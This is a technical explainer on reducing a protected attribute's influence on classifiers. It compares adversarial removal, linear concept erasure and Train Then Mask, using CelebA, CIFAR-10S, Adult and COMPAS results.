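# Proxy features and attribute conditioning: controlling a protected attribute's influence on a classifier without adversarial removal

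## Protected attributes, skewed training data and measures of group difference

A classifier learns to sort inputs into categories from examples that people have already sorted, and it can also learn any imbalance in those examples. A network that learns hair colour from photographs in which nearly all the blond people are women may treat a person's gender as evidence about their hair. Gender is then a *protected attribute*, a personal characteristic that, like age or ethnicity, should not drive the prediction. Hair colour is the *target task*, which is what the classifier should predict. Most attempts to break the link try to hide the attribute from the network. A smaller body of work instead gives the network the attribute during training, through a channel that the designer controls, and neutralises that channel at prediction.

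### A hair-colour classifier

The usual test case comes from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs that Liu, Luo and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild*. According to TensorFlow's dataset catalogue, it contains 202,599 images of 10,177 people. A professional labelling company marked every image for 40 yes-or-no attributes, including "Blond Hair", "Male", "Young" and "Attractive".

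*ExMap* (2024) breaks down the 162,770 training photographs by gender and hair: 71,629 non-blond women, 66,874 non-blond men, 22,880 blond women and 1,387 blond men. About 24% of the women and 2% of the men are blond, so the odds of blond hair are roughly 15 times higher for a woman. Training lowers the average error over all of these photographs, and guesses about a doubtful one, such as sandy hair under warm stage lighting, will be right more often if they use gender.

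Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) measured the consequence in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. After ordinary training, their network classified 94.8% of test photographs correctly on average, but only 41.1% in the worst of the four gender-and-hair groups. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) reports a similar figure, 45%, for blond men. On the training photographs, Sagawa and colleagues' network was right 99.9% of the time even in its worst group, so it had fitted nearly all the rare cases without learning much that carried over to new ones.

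*Information-Theoretic Bias Reduction via Causal View of Spurious Correlation* (Seo, Lee and Han, 2022) splits the network into two parts, c(x) = h(f(x)), which helps show where gender enters. The *encoder* f turns a photograph x into a list of numbers called the encoding (512 numbers in ResNet-18, a small standard image network). The *head* h, here a single linear layer, turns the encoding into a score for each class. Each training photograph also has a *group label*, the recorded value of the protected attribute for the person shown. *Bias features* are the parts of the image that reveal the attribute, such as a beard or make-up, and the parts of the encoding that respond to them.

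Zhang, Sang and Wang (2022) point out in *Fair Visual Recognition via Intervention with Proxy Features* that deleting a protected attribute works only for structured data, such as a table of job applicants with a gender column. In a photograph, the same pixels show a person's hair and give clues to their gender, and a network's encoding of the image does not separate the two either. Liu and colleagues trained a network to tell individual people apart without giving it any attribute labels, and found single units that responded to gender and to race.

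Even in a table, deleting a protected attribute can leave information about it in other columns, which researchers call redundant encoding. In *Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition*, Wang, Qinami and colleagues (2019) give the example of a bank that assesses a loan application without looking at gender. If the employment history lists "nurse", the applicant is probably a woman, but the bank cannot drop the employment history without making its assessment worse.

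### The equalized-odds gap

Equalized odds is a fairness criterion. In the wording of Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, it demands that the prediction and the protected attribute be independent conditional on the actual outcome. Among people who really are blond, in other words, a man and a woman should have the same chance of getting the answer "blond", and likewise for people who are not. The *equalized-odds gap* measures how far a classifier falls short. Zhang and colleagues compute it in 2022 as

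gap = (1/|T|) Σₜ | P(T̂ = t | T = t, B = b₀) − P(T̂ = t | T = t, B = b₁) |

Here T is the true class, T̂ is the predicted class, |T| is the number of classes, and b₀ and b₁ are the two groups. The measure is the absolute difference between the two groups' rates of correct predictions for each true class, averaged over the classes. Some papers write "T̂ = 1" in place of "T̂ = t", which gives the same result when there are two classes.

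The following counts are invented. They describe 1,000 test photographs in which hair colour and gender agree 90% of the time.

| Group | Photographs | Correct predictions | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blond women | 450 | 432 | 96% |
| Blond men | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| Non-blond women | 50 | 35 | 70% |
| Non-blond men | 450 | 441 | 98% |

The difference is 96 − 60 = 36 points for the blond class and 98 − 70 = 28 points for the non-blond class. The gap is the average of the two, 32 points.

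Two related criteria would give different results. Equal opportunity covers only the positive class, so it would count the 36-point difference and ignore the rest. Statistical parity compares how often the classifier labels members of each group "blond", regardless of their actual hair colour. By that measure, even a perfect classifier would show an 80-point difference on these photographs, because 90% of the women and 10% of the men in them are blond.

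### Two kinds of accuracy

The blond men and non-blond women in the table are *bias-conflicting examples*, which means they go against the skew of the training data. How much they count depends on the accuracy measure. *Same-distribution accuracy* uses test data with the same skew as the training data, and in the table it is 93.8% (938 correct out of 1,000). *Balanced accuracy* gives every combination of class and group equal weight, so it is the average of the four rates, 81%.

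Some researchers compute the balanced figure by resampling the test set until all four cells are the same size. Wang and colleagues instead keep every photograph and change its weight. If an attribute appears on N_m men and N_w women, each of those men gets a weight of (N_m + N_w)/(2N_m) and each of those women gets a weight of (N_m + N_w)/(2N_w), so both groups have the same total weight.

A classifier that uses only gender, labeling every woman "blond" and every man "not blond", is right on 900 of the 1,000 photographs, or 90%. But its accuracy in the four cells is 100%, 0%, 0% and 100%, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as random guessing, and its equalized-odds gap is 100 points.

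The relation between the two scores is simple when the classes are equal in size and the same share ρ of each follows the skew. Let a be the average rate of correct predictions on examples that follow the skew and c the average rate on bias-conflicting ones. Then

same-distribution accuracy = ρa + (1 − ρ)c

balanced accuracy = (a + c)/2

and the difference between them is (ρ − ½)(a − c). For the table this gives 0.4 × (97 − 65) = 12.8 points, as it should. If the skew-following examples do better in both classes, a − c is also the equalized-odds gap. The formulas matter for judging any remedy. At ρ = 0.9, a method that gives up one point on the skew-following majority must gain nine on the bias-conflicting minority to break even on same-distribution accuracy, but only one to break even on balanced accuracy. A method can therefore look costly on one score and beneficial on the other without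 any contradiction.

*Benign Shortcut for Debiasing* (Zhang, Sang and colleagues, 2023) reports the same split between the two scores on real data. For blond hair in CelebA, ordinary training gave a "Bias Accuracy" of 91.60% and a "Fair Accuracy" of 78.77%, with an equalized-odds gap of 40.82 points.

CelebA does not have the 90-10 split of the invented example. Most of its women are not blond, so the best rule based on gender alone predicts "not blond" for everyone, which is right for 85% of the training photographs. Gender can shift a borderline prediction but rarely determines it. Some experiments increase the skew. *HSFM* (2026), which still uses the blond-hair task as a benchmark, adds a version with 5,000 blond women and 5,000 non-blond men in training, against 100 blond men and 100 non-blond women.

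### What the scores miss

The gap means little without an accuracy figure, because a classifier that labels everyone "blond" has a gap of zero and a balanced accuracy of 50%.

Balanced accuracy can also improve without any change to the encoding. Seo and colleagues took a trained hair-colour network, froze the encoder and refitted only the head, resampling the data to even out the classes. Balanced accuracy rose by 8 points and worst-group accuracy by 19. This counts against the metric if the aim is to reuse the encoding for other tasks, since the encoding is no better, but a better head may be enough if the aim is fair predictions.

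Sample size is also a problem, because CelebA's official test split contains only 180 blond men. In one comparison, Sagawa and colleagues reported a worst-group accuracy of 47.8% for ordinary training, with a standard deviation of 3.7 points. An error of that size in the accuracy for blond men alone changes the balanced accuracy by about 0.9 points and the equalized-odds gap by about 1.9. Smaller differences between two methods on this task may well be noise.

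All of these measures also assume that the recorded labels are correct, and some of CelebA's labels are unreliable. *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (2022) re-annotated samples of the images and found errors in 43.40% of the "bald" labels but only 0.41% of the "not bald" ones. *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models* (2025) had classed "pale skin" as an objective attribute but reports that human annotators agree on it unusually poorly. "Attractive", a common target task in this literature, is subjective. In the training data of *Through a fair looking-glass* (2022), 67.91% of the images of women and 27.93% of the images of men have that label. A network could reproduce such labels equally well for both genders, with a gap of zero, and still reproduce any bias the labellers had.

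Kilbertus and colleagues prove more generally that a criterion such as equalized odds, which depends only on the joint distribution of prediction, attribute, features and outcome, cannot always determine whether the attribute affects the prediction through an objectionable causal path. This is because different causal structures can produce the same joint distribution.

### UTKFace

UTKFace, the second dataset that recurs in this work, has over 20,000 images of faces aged from 0 to 116. Each file name gives the person's age, gender (two values) and race (White, Black, Asian, Indian or Others). AICIP, the research group behind the dataset, says that the DEX algorithm estimated these labels and a human annotator then checked them. UTKFace is useful because experimenters can set the skew themselves. Zhang and colleagues discarded images until the conditional probability linking gender and ethnicity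 reached 0.9, and in another experiment varied it from 0.3 to 0.9.

### Three meanings of "proxy"

In most discussions of discrimination, a proxy is an ordinary variable that stands in for a protected attribute. For example, a postcode can indicate race where neighbourhoods are segregated. Kilbertus and colleagues list names, visual features and languages spoken at home as proxies. They argue for keeping such variables distinct from the attribute itself, partly because an experimenter can change the name on an application but not the applicant's race. Bias features in a photograph are also proxies in this sense.

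"Proxy" can also mean an estimate of a missing group label. The DEX output behind UTKFace is close to this. Sagawa and colleagues tried something similar on CelebA with a training method that minimises the worst group's error instead of the average error. They replaced the "Male" label with "Wearing Lipstick" and four irrelevant attributes. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% using the true label and 37.8% when training on the average error. Here a rough substitute label kept most of the benefit, though lipstick is an unusually good clue to gender among celebrities.

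A *proxy feature* is an artificial vector, chosen by group label, that the designer attaches to the encoding during training so that the network can get its information about the attribute from the vector instead of the face. The vector does not occur in the data, and it is not an estimate of the attribute, since the designer already has the group label. Zhang and colleagues introduced the term in 2022, and their 2023 paper calls the same device a shortcut feature.

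### Hiding the attribute or supplying it

Wang and colleagues distinguish two strategies for dealing with bias features. "Fairness through blindness" tries to keep the attribute out of the encoding, usually by adversarial removal, which trains the encoder so that a second network cannot recover the attribute from it. This may also remove information that the task needs, as in the nurse example. "Fairness through awareness" first encodes the attribute explicitly and then cancels its effect, so training does not push the encoder to discard anything. However, neutralising the supplied channel at prediction removes only the influence that passes through that channel, and the bias features are still in the photograph. The strategy works to the extent that the network learned during training to take the attribute from the channel rather than from the face.

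## Adversarial removal of the attribute

Adversarial removal trains the encoder against a second network, the adversary, until the adversary can predict the group label from the encoding no better than by guessing. The head receives only the encoding, so if the encoding contains no information about a person's gender, the prediction cannot depend on gender.

### The minimax objective

Write f for the encoder and h for the head, as before, and a for the adversary. For a photograph x with true class t and group label b, training looks for

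min over f and h, max over a, of L(h(f(x)), t) − λ L(a(f(x)), b)

averaged over the training photographs. L is the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that a network gave to the right answer. The weight λ sets how much hiding the attribute counts against getting the task right. The adversary comes under "max" because the whole expression rises when the adversary's own loss falls. Each round of training has four steps:

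1. The encoder turns a batch of photographs into encodings. The head predicts hair colour from them and the adversary predicts gender.
2. The adversary's weights change so as to lower the adversary's loss.
3. The head's weights change so as to lower the task loss.
4. The encoder's weights change so as to lower the task loss and raise the adversary's loss.

With two equally common groups, an adversary that always gives each gender a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69. One that gives the correct gender a probability of 90% has a loss of 0.11, and step 4 pushes that loss back up.

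### Variants of the encoder update

*Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) uses gradient reversal, which carries out all the updates in a single pass. A layer between the encoder and the adversary leaves the encoding unchanged during the forward computation. During backpropagation, it multiplies the adversary's gradient by −λ, so the encoder moves in the direction that increases the adversary's loss.

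Training the encoder to raise the adversary's loss can fail, because an adversary that is confidently wrong has a very high loss, but reversing its predictions still reveals the attribute. The uniform confusion loss avoids this problem by training the encoder to minimize −(1/k) Σ log q_b, where k is the number of groups and q_b is the probability that the adversary assigns to group b. With two groups, this loss is 0.69 when the adversary predicts 50-50 and 1.20 when it predicts 90-10, regardless of which group is correct.

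Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, add a gradient projection. (This is a different Zhang from the author of the proxy-feature papers.) Let g be the gradient of the task loss with respect to the classifier's weights, and u the gradient of the adversary's loss with respect to the same weights. The weights move against

g − proj_u(g) − αu

where proj_u(g) is the part of g that lies along u, and α plays the role of λ. Suppose g = (2, 1), u = (1, 0) and α = 0.5. Without the projection the expression is (1.5, 1), and a step against it lowers the first weight, which also lowers the adversary's loss. The penalty is there, but the task gradient outweighs it and the attribute becomes easier to recover. With the projection the expression is (−0.5, 1), and the same step raises the adversary's loss.

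In this version the adversary receives the classifier's output instead of the encoding. The method aims at statistical parity if the adversary receives only the output, and at equalized odds if it also receives the true class, because it then gains only from information in the output about the group that the true class does not already give. *Adversarial Mitigation*, from the documentation of the fairness toolkit Fairlearn, describes an implementation that offers the same choice. Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell prove that the classifier meets the chosen criterion if training converges and a strong enough adversary gains nothing from the output. Their convergence argument assumes that the adversary's loss is convex in the adversary's weights and concave in the classifier's, which they concede is not true of most neural networks.

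Their own test used Adult, a standard dataset of 1994 US census records, to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, with sex as the protected attribute. Accuracy fell only from 86.0% to 84.5%, and the error rates they report imply that the equalized-odds gap shrank from 7.5 points to 0.8. Most of the reduction came from making the better-served group worse off, as the classifier missed more high-earning men and wrongly classified more low-earning women as earning above $50,000.

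Other researchers have found the result hard to repeat. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) reports that adversarial training on Adult gave an equalized-odds difference of 14.2 ± 8.6 points and an accuracy of 81.6%. Adding a penalty term to the loss, with no adversary, gave a difference of 2.4 points and an accuracy of 83.0%. Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell themselves call adversarial training "touchy" because it diverges quickly when the settings are badly chosen. To get good results, they had to raise α steadily during training while shrinking the step size.

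### Useful information that goes with the attribute

In the earlier loan example, an adversary would penalise the encoder for keeping the word "nurse", whatever its value for the task.

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove a lower limit on what this costs. Let p₀ and p₁ be the shares of the two groups that truly belong to the positive class (the base rates), and let e₀ and e₁ be the classifier's error rates in the two groups. If the classifier satisfies statistical parity, then

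e₀ + e₁ ≥ |p₀ − p₁|

Under statistical parity, the classifier labels the same share r of each group positive. If 24% of a group is blond and the classifier labels only 10% blond, it must be wrong about at least 14% of the group. In general, e₀ ≥ |p₀ − r| and e₁ ≥ |p₁ − r|, and adding these inequalities gives the bound. An encoding that hides the group completely forces statistical parity on every head that uses it, so the bound applies to all of those heads.

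In CelebA, about 24% of women and 2% of men have blond hair. If a blond-hair classifier hid gender perfectly, its error rates for women and men would add up to at least 22 percentage points, so at least one would be 11% or more. The overall error would be at least 9%, with the minimum reached if all the mistakes fell on men, the smaller group. Ordinary training has an error of about 5%.

If some difference between the groups' positive rates remains, the bound shrinks by that difference. Partial removal can therefore be cheap, as Zhao and Gordon's own experiment on Adult shows:

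| Adversary's weight | Overall error | Sum of group errors | Statistical parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 15.7% | 27.5 points | 18.9 points |
| 1 | 16.2% | 28.6 points | 11.3 points |
| 5 | 16.6% | 29.5 points | 3.2 points |
| 50 | 20.1% | 36.0 points | 2.8 points |

Raising the adversary's weight to 5 removed most of the parity gap and lowered accuracy by 0.9 points. Raising it to 50 lowered accuracy by another 3.5 points and barely reduced the gap further. Under exact parity, the sum of errors on this data must be at least 19.7 points, and even the network without an adversary was well above that. Zhao and Gordon also prove a result in favour of removal: if the best decision rule is nearly the same for both groups and the labels have little noise, hiding the group brings their error rates close together. On Adult, the difference in error rates fell only from 11.5 points to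 11.2 at the highest weight.

The bound does not directly limit balanced accuracy, because in a balanced test set the base rates are equal and the right-hand side is zero. It is also not an argument against equalized odds, which a perfect classifier satisfies whatever the base rates.

*Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) compares hiding the group across the whole population, which leads to statistical parity, with hiding it only among people of the same true class, which leads to equalized odds. The main comparison used normalizing flows, a kind of invertible network, because they removed more information about the group than an adversary did. The paper measures performance by AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing). On a version of Adult with half of the positive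 cases removed from the group with the lower positive rate, hiding the group everywhere lowered AUROC from 0.89 to 0.79 and widened the equalized-odds difference from 0.28 to 0.40. Hiding it within each class gave an AUROC of 0.86 and a difference of 0.08. Hiding the group everywhere widened the difference in four of five tabular datasets.

Results were better on chest X-rays, where both kinds of hiding narrowed the equalized-odds difference while lowering AUROC by about 0.01. A newly trained classifier could still recover the patient's group with an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.65. Parikh and colleagues suggest that adversarial removal may have succeeded in earlier work because it didn't remove the attribute completely. Ordinary networks encode the group more strongly than the task requires, and reducing the excess helps. This is probably the best argument for adversarial removal, but it supports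 a moderate penalty rather than the stated goal of an encoding without the attribute.

### Information that survives the adversary

When the training data are skewed, the attribute helps to predict the target. Task updates therefore push the encoder to keep information about the attribute, while adversarial updates push it to remove that information. Training settles where the two pressures balance, and the encoder may still carry information about the attribute at that point.

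Elazar and Goldberg measured how much information about a protected attribute remains in a network's encodings after adversarial removal. They trained networks on tweets to predict either sentiment or whether a tweet addressed another user, with the writer's race, gender or age as the protected attribute. The race labels came from a model of dialect and location. After training, they froze the encoder and trained a new network, called the attacker, to predict the attribute from the encodings. The data were balanced, so guessing would be 50% accurate.

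For sentiment and race, the encoder still held information about race after adversarial training. The adversary's accuracy was 49.0% at the end of training, close to chance, but a new attacker with the same architecture and training data reached 56.0%, and 59.7% on tweets that had played no part in the adversarial training. Without any adversary, the attacker reached 64.5%. The encoder had adapted to one particular adversary, and a newly trained network could find information that this adversary had missed. Sentiment accuracy fell from 67.4% to 64.7%. In a second task with race, task accuracy did not fall (81.2% before and 81.5% after), but the attacker still reached 63.1%.

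Skewing the data made the attribute harder to remove. When race and sentiment were correlated in training, the attacker's accuracy was 73.5% without an adversary and 60.6% with one, compared with 64.5% and 56.0% when the data was balanced. This is consistent with the idea that the task loss leads the model to encode the attribute again.

Strengthening the adversary was only partly effective. Larger adversaries helped only in some settings. At λ = 5, the sentiment classifier did no better than chance. Using five adversaries at once lowered the attacker's accuracy to 54.8% on the balanced data, but with ten the main task failed to train.

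An attacker's success shows that the adversary's score during training is not evidence of removal. It does not prove that the head uses the attribute, since the head may ignore information that a dedicated network can find.

### The CIFAR-10S experiment

Wang and colleagues built a test, CIFAR-10S, in which they controlled the skew exactly. They started from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of object, with 5,000 training images of each. They converted 5% of the training images to greyscale in five of the classes and 95% in the other five. CIFAR-10S therefore has 25,000 colour and 25,000 greyscale training images, and whether an image is in colour stands in for the protected attribute. The test set contains every test image twice, once in colour and once in greyscale, so the mean score is a balanced accuracy.

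The skew reduces accuracy. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10S classified 89.0% of the colour test images correctly, while the same architecture trained only on greyscale images scored 93.0% on them. The network trained on CIFAR-10S had learned to link colour with the five mostly coloured classes.

Wang and colleagues then trained two adversarial versions, holding out 10,000 images to tune the settings. The bias score in the table measures how far the images assigned to each class depart from a 50-50 split between colour and greyscale, averaged over the ten classes. A score of 0.1 means a 60-40 split.

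| Training | Colour | Greyscale | Mean | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.0% | 88.0% | 88.5% | 0.074 |
| Uniform confusion loss | 83.8% | 83.9% | 83.8% | 0.101 |
| Gradient reversal with projection | 84.6% | 83.5% | 84.1% | 0.094 |

The means cover five training runs, with margins of about one point for the adversarial versions, so noise cannot explain the loss. Because the test set is balanced, a network that stopped relying on colour should have gained accuracy, but these networks lost more than four points and their bias scores got worse. In Wang and colleagues' plots of the encodings, the adversary had mixed colour with greyscale images but had also blurred class boundaries. Oversampling the rare combinations gave 89.1% accuracy, and using separate outputs for colour and greyscale (covered in a later section) gave 92.0%.

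Adversarial training only partly removed the attribute. A linear classifier could tell colour from greyscale with 99.0% accuracy from the ordinary network's features and 78.2% after adversarial training, where guessing gives 50%. Zhao and Gordon's bound explains why complete removal was not feasible. The five mostly coloured classes make up 95% of the colour training images and 5% of the greyscale ones. On data with that skew, a network that completely removed the difference from its features would have error rates on colour and greyscale images that add up to at least 90 percentage points.

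Wang and colleagues also trained a network on colour images alone, so that it had no skew to learn from. A linear classifier could still tell colour from greyscale with 82% accuracy from the network's features. Features that are useful for recognising objects evidently respond to colour anyway, so an adversary that suppresses this response will probably suppress some useful features too. After adversarial training the accuracy was 78.2%, close to the 82% found without skew, which suggests that the adversary removed roughly what the skew had added and then began to remove some of the response to colour that object recognition produces anyway.

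A 95-5 skew is extreme, and colour is a much simpler attribute than gender. But adversarial training again did worse than ordinary training when Wang and colleagues replaced the greyscale images with ImageNet pictures of the same classes. Ordinary training scored 79.4%, and the adversarial versions scored 74.1% and 73.1%. An adversarial network also did worse on CelebA faces.

Other studies report milder results. *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification* (2026) applies an adversary to classifiers that first predict human-readable concepts and then a class. Accuracy fell by 0.7% to 1.3% and the bias measure improved by around 1.5%, a better trade-off than deleting the biased concepts. In *Fair Visual Recognition in Limited Data Regime using Self-Supervision and Self-Distillation*, Mazumder, Singh and Namboodiri (2021) cut CIFAR-10S to 5%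 of its size and added two general training aids. One trains the network to encode two altered copies of an image similarly, and the other trains a second copy of the network to match the first one's outputs. The adversarial method's bias score fell by 82%, but the same aids cut the ordinary network's score by 78%, so most of the improvement came from the aids rather than the adversary.

### Linear removal

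Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) recount in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* that many researchers responded to the failures of adversarial training by settling for a smaller goal, linear removal. It leaves the trained encoder alone and edits its encodings afterwards. LEACE, a widely used method, changes the encodings as little as possible while giving both groups the same average encoding. On the data used to fit it, no linear classifier can then beat a constant guess. A formula gives the solution directly, which avoids the instability of training networks against each other.

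LEACE's guarantee does not extend to nonlinear classifiers. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied LEACE to 85 pairs of CelebA attributes, using four large pretrained encoders. On the fitting data, a linear classifier scored an AUROC of exactly 0.5, which is chance level. On new photographs, a small nonlinear network recovered the attribute with an average AUROC of 0.863 to 0.903, depending on the encoder.

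He and colleagues also prove that removal across the whole population conflicts with equal treatment within each class. Suppose a score averages 1 for blond people and 0 for everyone else, regardless of gender. On CelebA its average is 0.24 for women and 0.02 for men, because more of the women are blond. LEACE has to make those averages equal, which it can do only by erasing the hair signal or by scoring men and women with the same hair colour differently. Training against a perfect adversary that sees only the encoding would force the same choice.

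Their remedy, TC-LEACE, equalises the group averages separately within each true class. They tested it on chest X-rays, where the task was to detect a collapsed lung and the attribute was the presence of a chest tube, which doctors often insert to treat the condition. A linear classifier's AUROC on the task was 0.907 before removal, 0.731 after LEACE and 0.865 after TC-LEACE. A nonlinear classifier lost only 0.021 with LEACE, so LEACE mainly harms linear heads, which image classifiers usually have. After either method, a nonlinear attacker could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis with an AUROC of about 0.77. On CelebA, TC-LEACE's advantage appeared mainly where task and attribute were strongly associated, and across all 85 pairs it was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

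Holstege and colleagues propose another method, SPLICE, which equalises the overall averages but preserves the covariance between the encoding and the target label. In tests on biographies and online comments, its lead over LEACE grew as the task and the attribute became more correlated. But they also prove that the two methods give identical predictions if the designer refits a linear head without regularisation (a penalty on large weights), because both delete the same directions from the encoding.

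## Training with the attribute and fixing it at prediction

Removal methods lose accuracy when they delete useful information along with the attribute. Econometricians usually handle correlated variables by keeping the attribute in the model while they estimate what every other feature contributes. A designer who does not want the attribute to affect predictions can then set it to the same value for everyone at prediction time. This is easiest to follow with tabular data, where the attribute has its own column.

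### Omitted-variable bias

When a model lacks a variable that affects the outcome, it assigns part of that variable's effect to features correlated with it. Econometricians call this *omitted-variable bias*. Suppose an employer's past ratings of job applicants equal q − a, where q measures qualifications and a is the group label, 0 or 1 with equal frequency. The employer has therefore taken one point off everyone in group 1. The records also contain a feature w, such as a score for the applicant's hobbies, which equals a plus independent noise with variance 0.25. The employer did not consider hobbies when rating applicants, and q is independent of both a and w.

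A regression of the ratings on q and w, without a, uses w as a proxy for a. The variance of a is 0.25, so w has a variance of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, and its covariance with a is 0.25. The best linear estimate of a therefore rises by 0.25/0.5 = 0.5 for every unit of w. Since a lowers the rating by one point, w gets a weight of −0.5. If the regression includes a, w gets a weight of 0 and a gets a weight of −1. Setting a to 0.5 for everyone at prediction gives each applicant a score of q − 0.5, which ranks applicants by their qualifications.

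| Model | Score | Average penalty for group 1 at equal q | Mean squared error against past ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a | q − a | 1 | 0 |
| Without a | q − 0.25 − 0.5w | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| With a, then a = 0.5 for everyone | q − 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |

Leaving a out only halves the penalty. It also creates an arbitrary difference within each group. If two equally qualified members of group 0 have hobby scores one point apart, their predicted ratings differ by half a point. Fixing a at 0.5 removes both problems but reproduces the past ratings worst of the three models. This worse fit is a drawback only if the one-point deduction was accurate rather than unfair.

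In general, if a regression omits a, its weight on w is w's own effect plus the product of a's effect and the slope of a on w. Suppose that hobbies did count and the ratings were q + 0.3w − a. Omitting a would then give w a weight of 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, which has the wrong sign. Including a gives w the correct weight of 0.3, which doesn't change when the designer fixes a at prediction. Deleting w because it reveals the group would lose this contribution.

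Here too, which model is more accurate depends on the ratings used for comparison. Against ratings without the deduction, q + 0.3w, the fixed model is exact apart from a constant, while deleting w leaves a mean squared error of 0.045. Against the recorded ratings, deleting w gives the lower error (0.145 against 0.25), because in this example the loss of w happens to offset part of the missing deduction.

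Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022), in *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, give a similar example in which some loan clerks set interest rates by salary and race. A model trained on their decisions without race as an input will weight the applicant's neighbourhood in proportion to its correlation with race. This reproduces redlining, in which banks denied loans to certain racial groups based on where they lived.

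### Train Then Mask

Ghili, Kazemi and Karbasi (2018), in *Eliminating Latent Discrimination*, turned the idea into Train Then Mask, a method for classifiers. They distinguish *explicit discrimination*, where a classifier gives different scores to two people who differ only in the protected attribute, from *latent discrimination*, where it uses other features as stand-ins for the attribute.

Latent discrimination is hard to observe directly, so Ghili and colleagues look for a symptom of it, a changed order within a group. Let h* be the most accurate classifier that uses all features, including the attribute. Since h* has the attribute itself, it does not need stand-ins, and they treat its ranking of people within each group as fair. Another classifier h is free of latent discrimination if, for any two members x and x′ of the same group,

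h*(x) = h*(x′) implies h(x) = h(x′), and h*(x) > h*(x′) implies h(x) ≥ h(x′).

The hiring model without a fails this test, because it separates equally qualified members of the same group by their hobbies. The algorithm that passes it has three steps:

1. Train h* on all features, including the protected attribute.
2. Set the attribute to the same value, such as 0, for every person.
3. Add a constant τ to every score and choose the τ that gives the highest accuracy on held-out data. The classifier answers "yes" if the total is above ½.

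The third step corrects the shift that the second one causes. In the hiring example, setting a to 0 raises the score of everyone in group 1 by a point, so too many applicants would pass the old threshold. A designer who cares more about group differences than accuracy can choose another τ. A later section covers such controls.

The definition relies heavily on h*. If the employer had also marked down women with children more than other women, h* would learn that ranking, and the ranking would pass the test as fair. Train Then Mask removes a penalty that applies to a whole group but keeps any bias that distinguishes between the group's members.

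### Separability

The guarantee holds for classifiers with *separability*, which means that the attribute enters the model apart from all other features:

h(x) = g(a, K(other features))

The function K reduces everything except the attribute to a single number, and g combines that number with the attribute. Logistic regression has this form, because it adds a term for the attribute to a weighted sum of the other features and converts the total into a probability.

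Suppose h* is separable and g rises with K in both groups. Then h* ranks one member of a group above another only if the first has a higher K. K doesn't change when the designer sets a to 0 for everyone, so the order within each group stays the same. Ghili and colleagues prove that the masked classifier is then free of both faults for every τ, and that with the most accurate choice of τ, it is the most accurate of all classifiers free of both.

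Without separability, masking can reverse the ranking within a group. For example, long employment might raise the predicted creditworthiness of older applicants and lower that of younger ones. If the designer then sets everyone's age to "older", the young applicants whom h* ranked lowest rank highest in their group. No classifier that ignores age can preserve both groups' rankings unless it gives tied scores to people whom h* ranks differently. Ghili and colleagues prove that if the definition rules out such ties, a classifier can meet it only when h* is separable.

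A neural network that receives the attribute as an ordinary input can combine it with other features in its hidden layers, so the network need not be separable. The image methods attach the attribute's vector to the encoding. If only a linear head follows, the vector's contribution to each score is added to the encoding's.

### Tests on Adult, German Credit and COMPAS

Ghili and colleagues tested the method on three datasets. Adult, also used in the adversarial removal experiments, contains data on 48,842 people, with sex as the protected attribute. German Credit contains data on 1,000 people labeled as good or bad credit risks, with age as the protected attribute. COMPAS contains the criminal histories of 5,915 black and white Americans, and the task is to predict whether a convicted person will commit another crime within two years.

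For each dataset they trained a linear support vector machine (SVM), which is separable, and a neural network with three hidden layers, which is not. The group gap in the table is the statistical parity gap. A reversed pair is two people in the same group whom the classifier and h* rank in opposite orders.

| Data and model | Accuracy: all features / attribute omitted / masked | Group gap in points: all / omitted / masked | Reversed pairs: omitted / masked |
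|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, SVM | 82.5% / 82.4% / 82.3% | 17.0 / 16.3 / 9.2 | 1.6% / 0% |
| Adult, network | 82.5% / 82.4% / 82.3% | 17.3 / 16.7 / 10.1 | 8.3% / 5.8% |
| German Credit, SVM | 75% / 73% / 74% | 26 / 23 / 19 | 1.6% / 0% |
| German Credit, network | 72% / 69% / 73% | 23 / 17 / 16 | 32.5% / 26.4% |
| COMPAS, SVM | 76.8% / 76.5% / 76.6% | 35 / 22 / 20 | 0.5% / 0% |
| COMPAS, network | 76.7% / 74.1% / 74.0% | 35 / 25 / 22 | 9.5% / 7.6% |

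The clearest result is on the Adult dataset. Omitting sex barely changed the SVM's group gap, while masking it cut the gap by almost half and lowered accuracy by 0.2 points. That loss is small but not trivial, because always predicting a low income is already 75.6% accurate. The share of men with a high predicted income fell from 24.8% to 18.8%, while the share of women rose only from 7.8% to 9.6%, so the gap narrowed mostly because fewer men were predicted to have a high income.

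On COMPAS, omitting race accounted for most of the effect, and masking added only two or three points. The figures are averages of ten runs, reported without margins of error, and differences of a point or two on a dataset as small as German Credit may be noise.

Data massaging, an older method that relabels some training examples until the groups' positive rates match, closed more of the group gap than masking did. It reduced the SVM's gap on Adult to 5.3 points, but it also lowered accuracy to 80.7% and reversed 10.9% of same-group pairs.

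The zeros for the SVMs follow from the theorem, so they confirm that the method was implemented correctly but are not independent evidence of fairness. The networks, however, still reversed between 5.8% and 26.4% of pairs after masking. Setting everyone's attribute to one group's value leaves that group's order unchanged, so all of these reversals are within the other group, whose reversal rate must be higher than the table shows.

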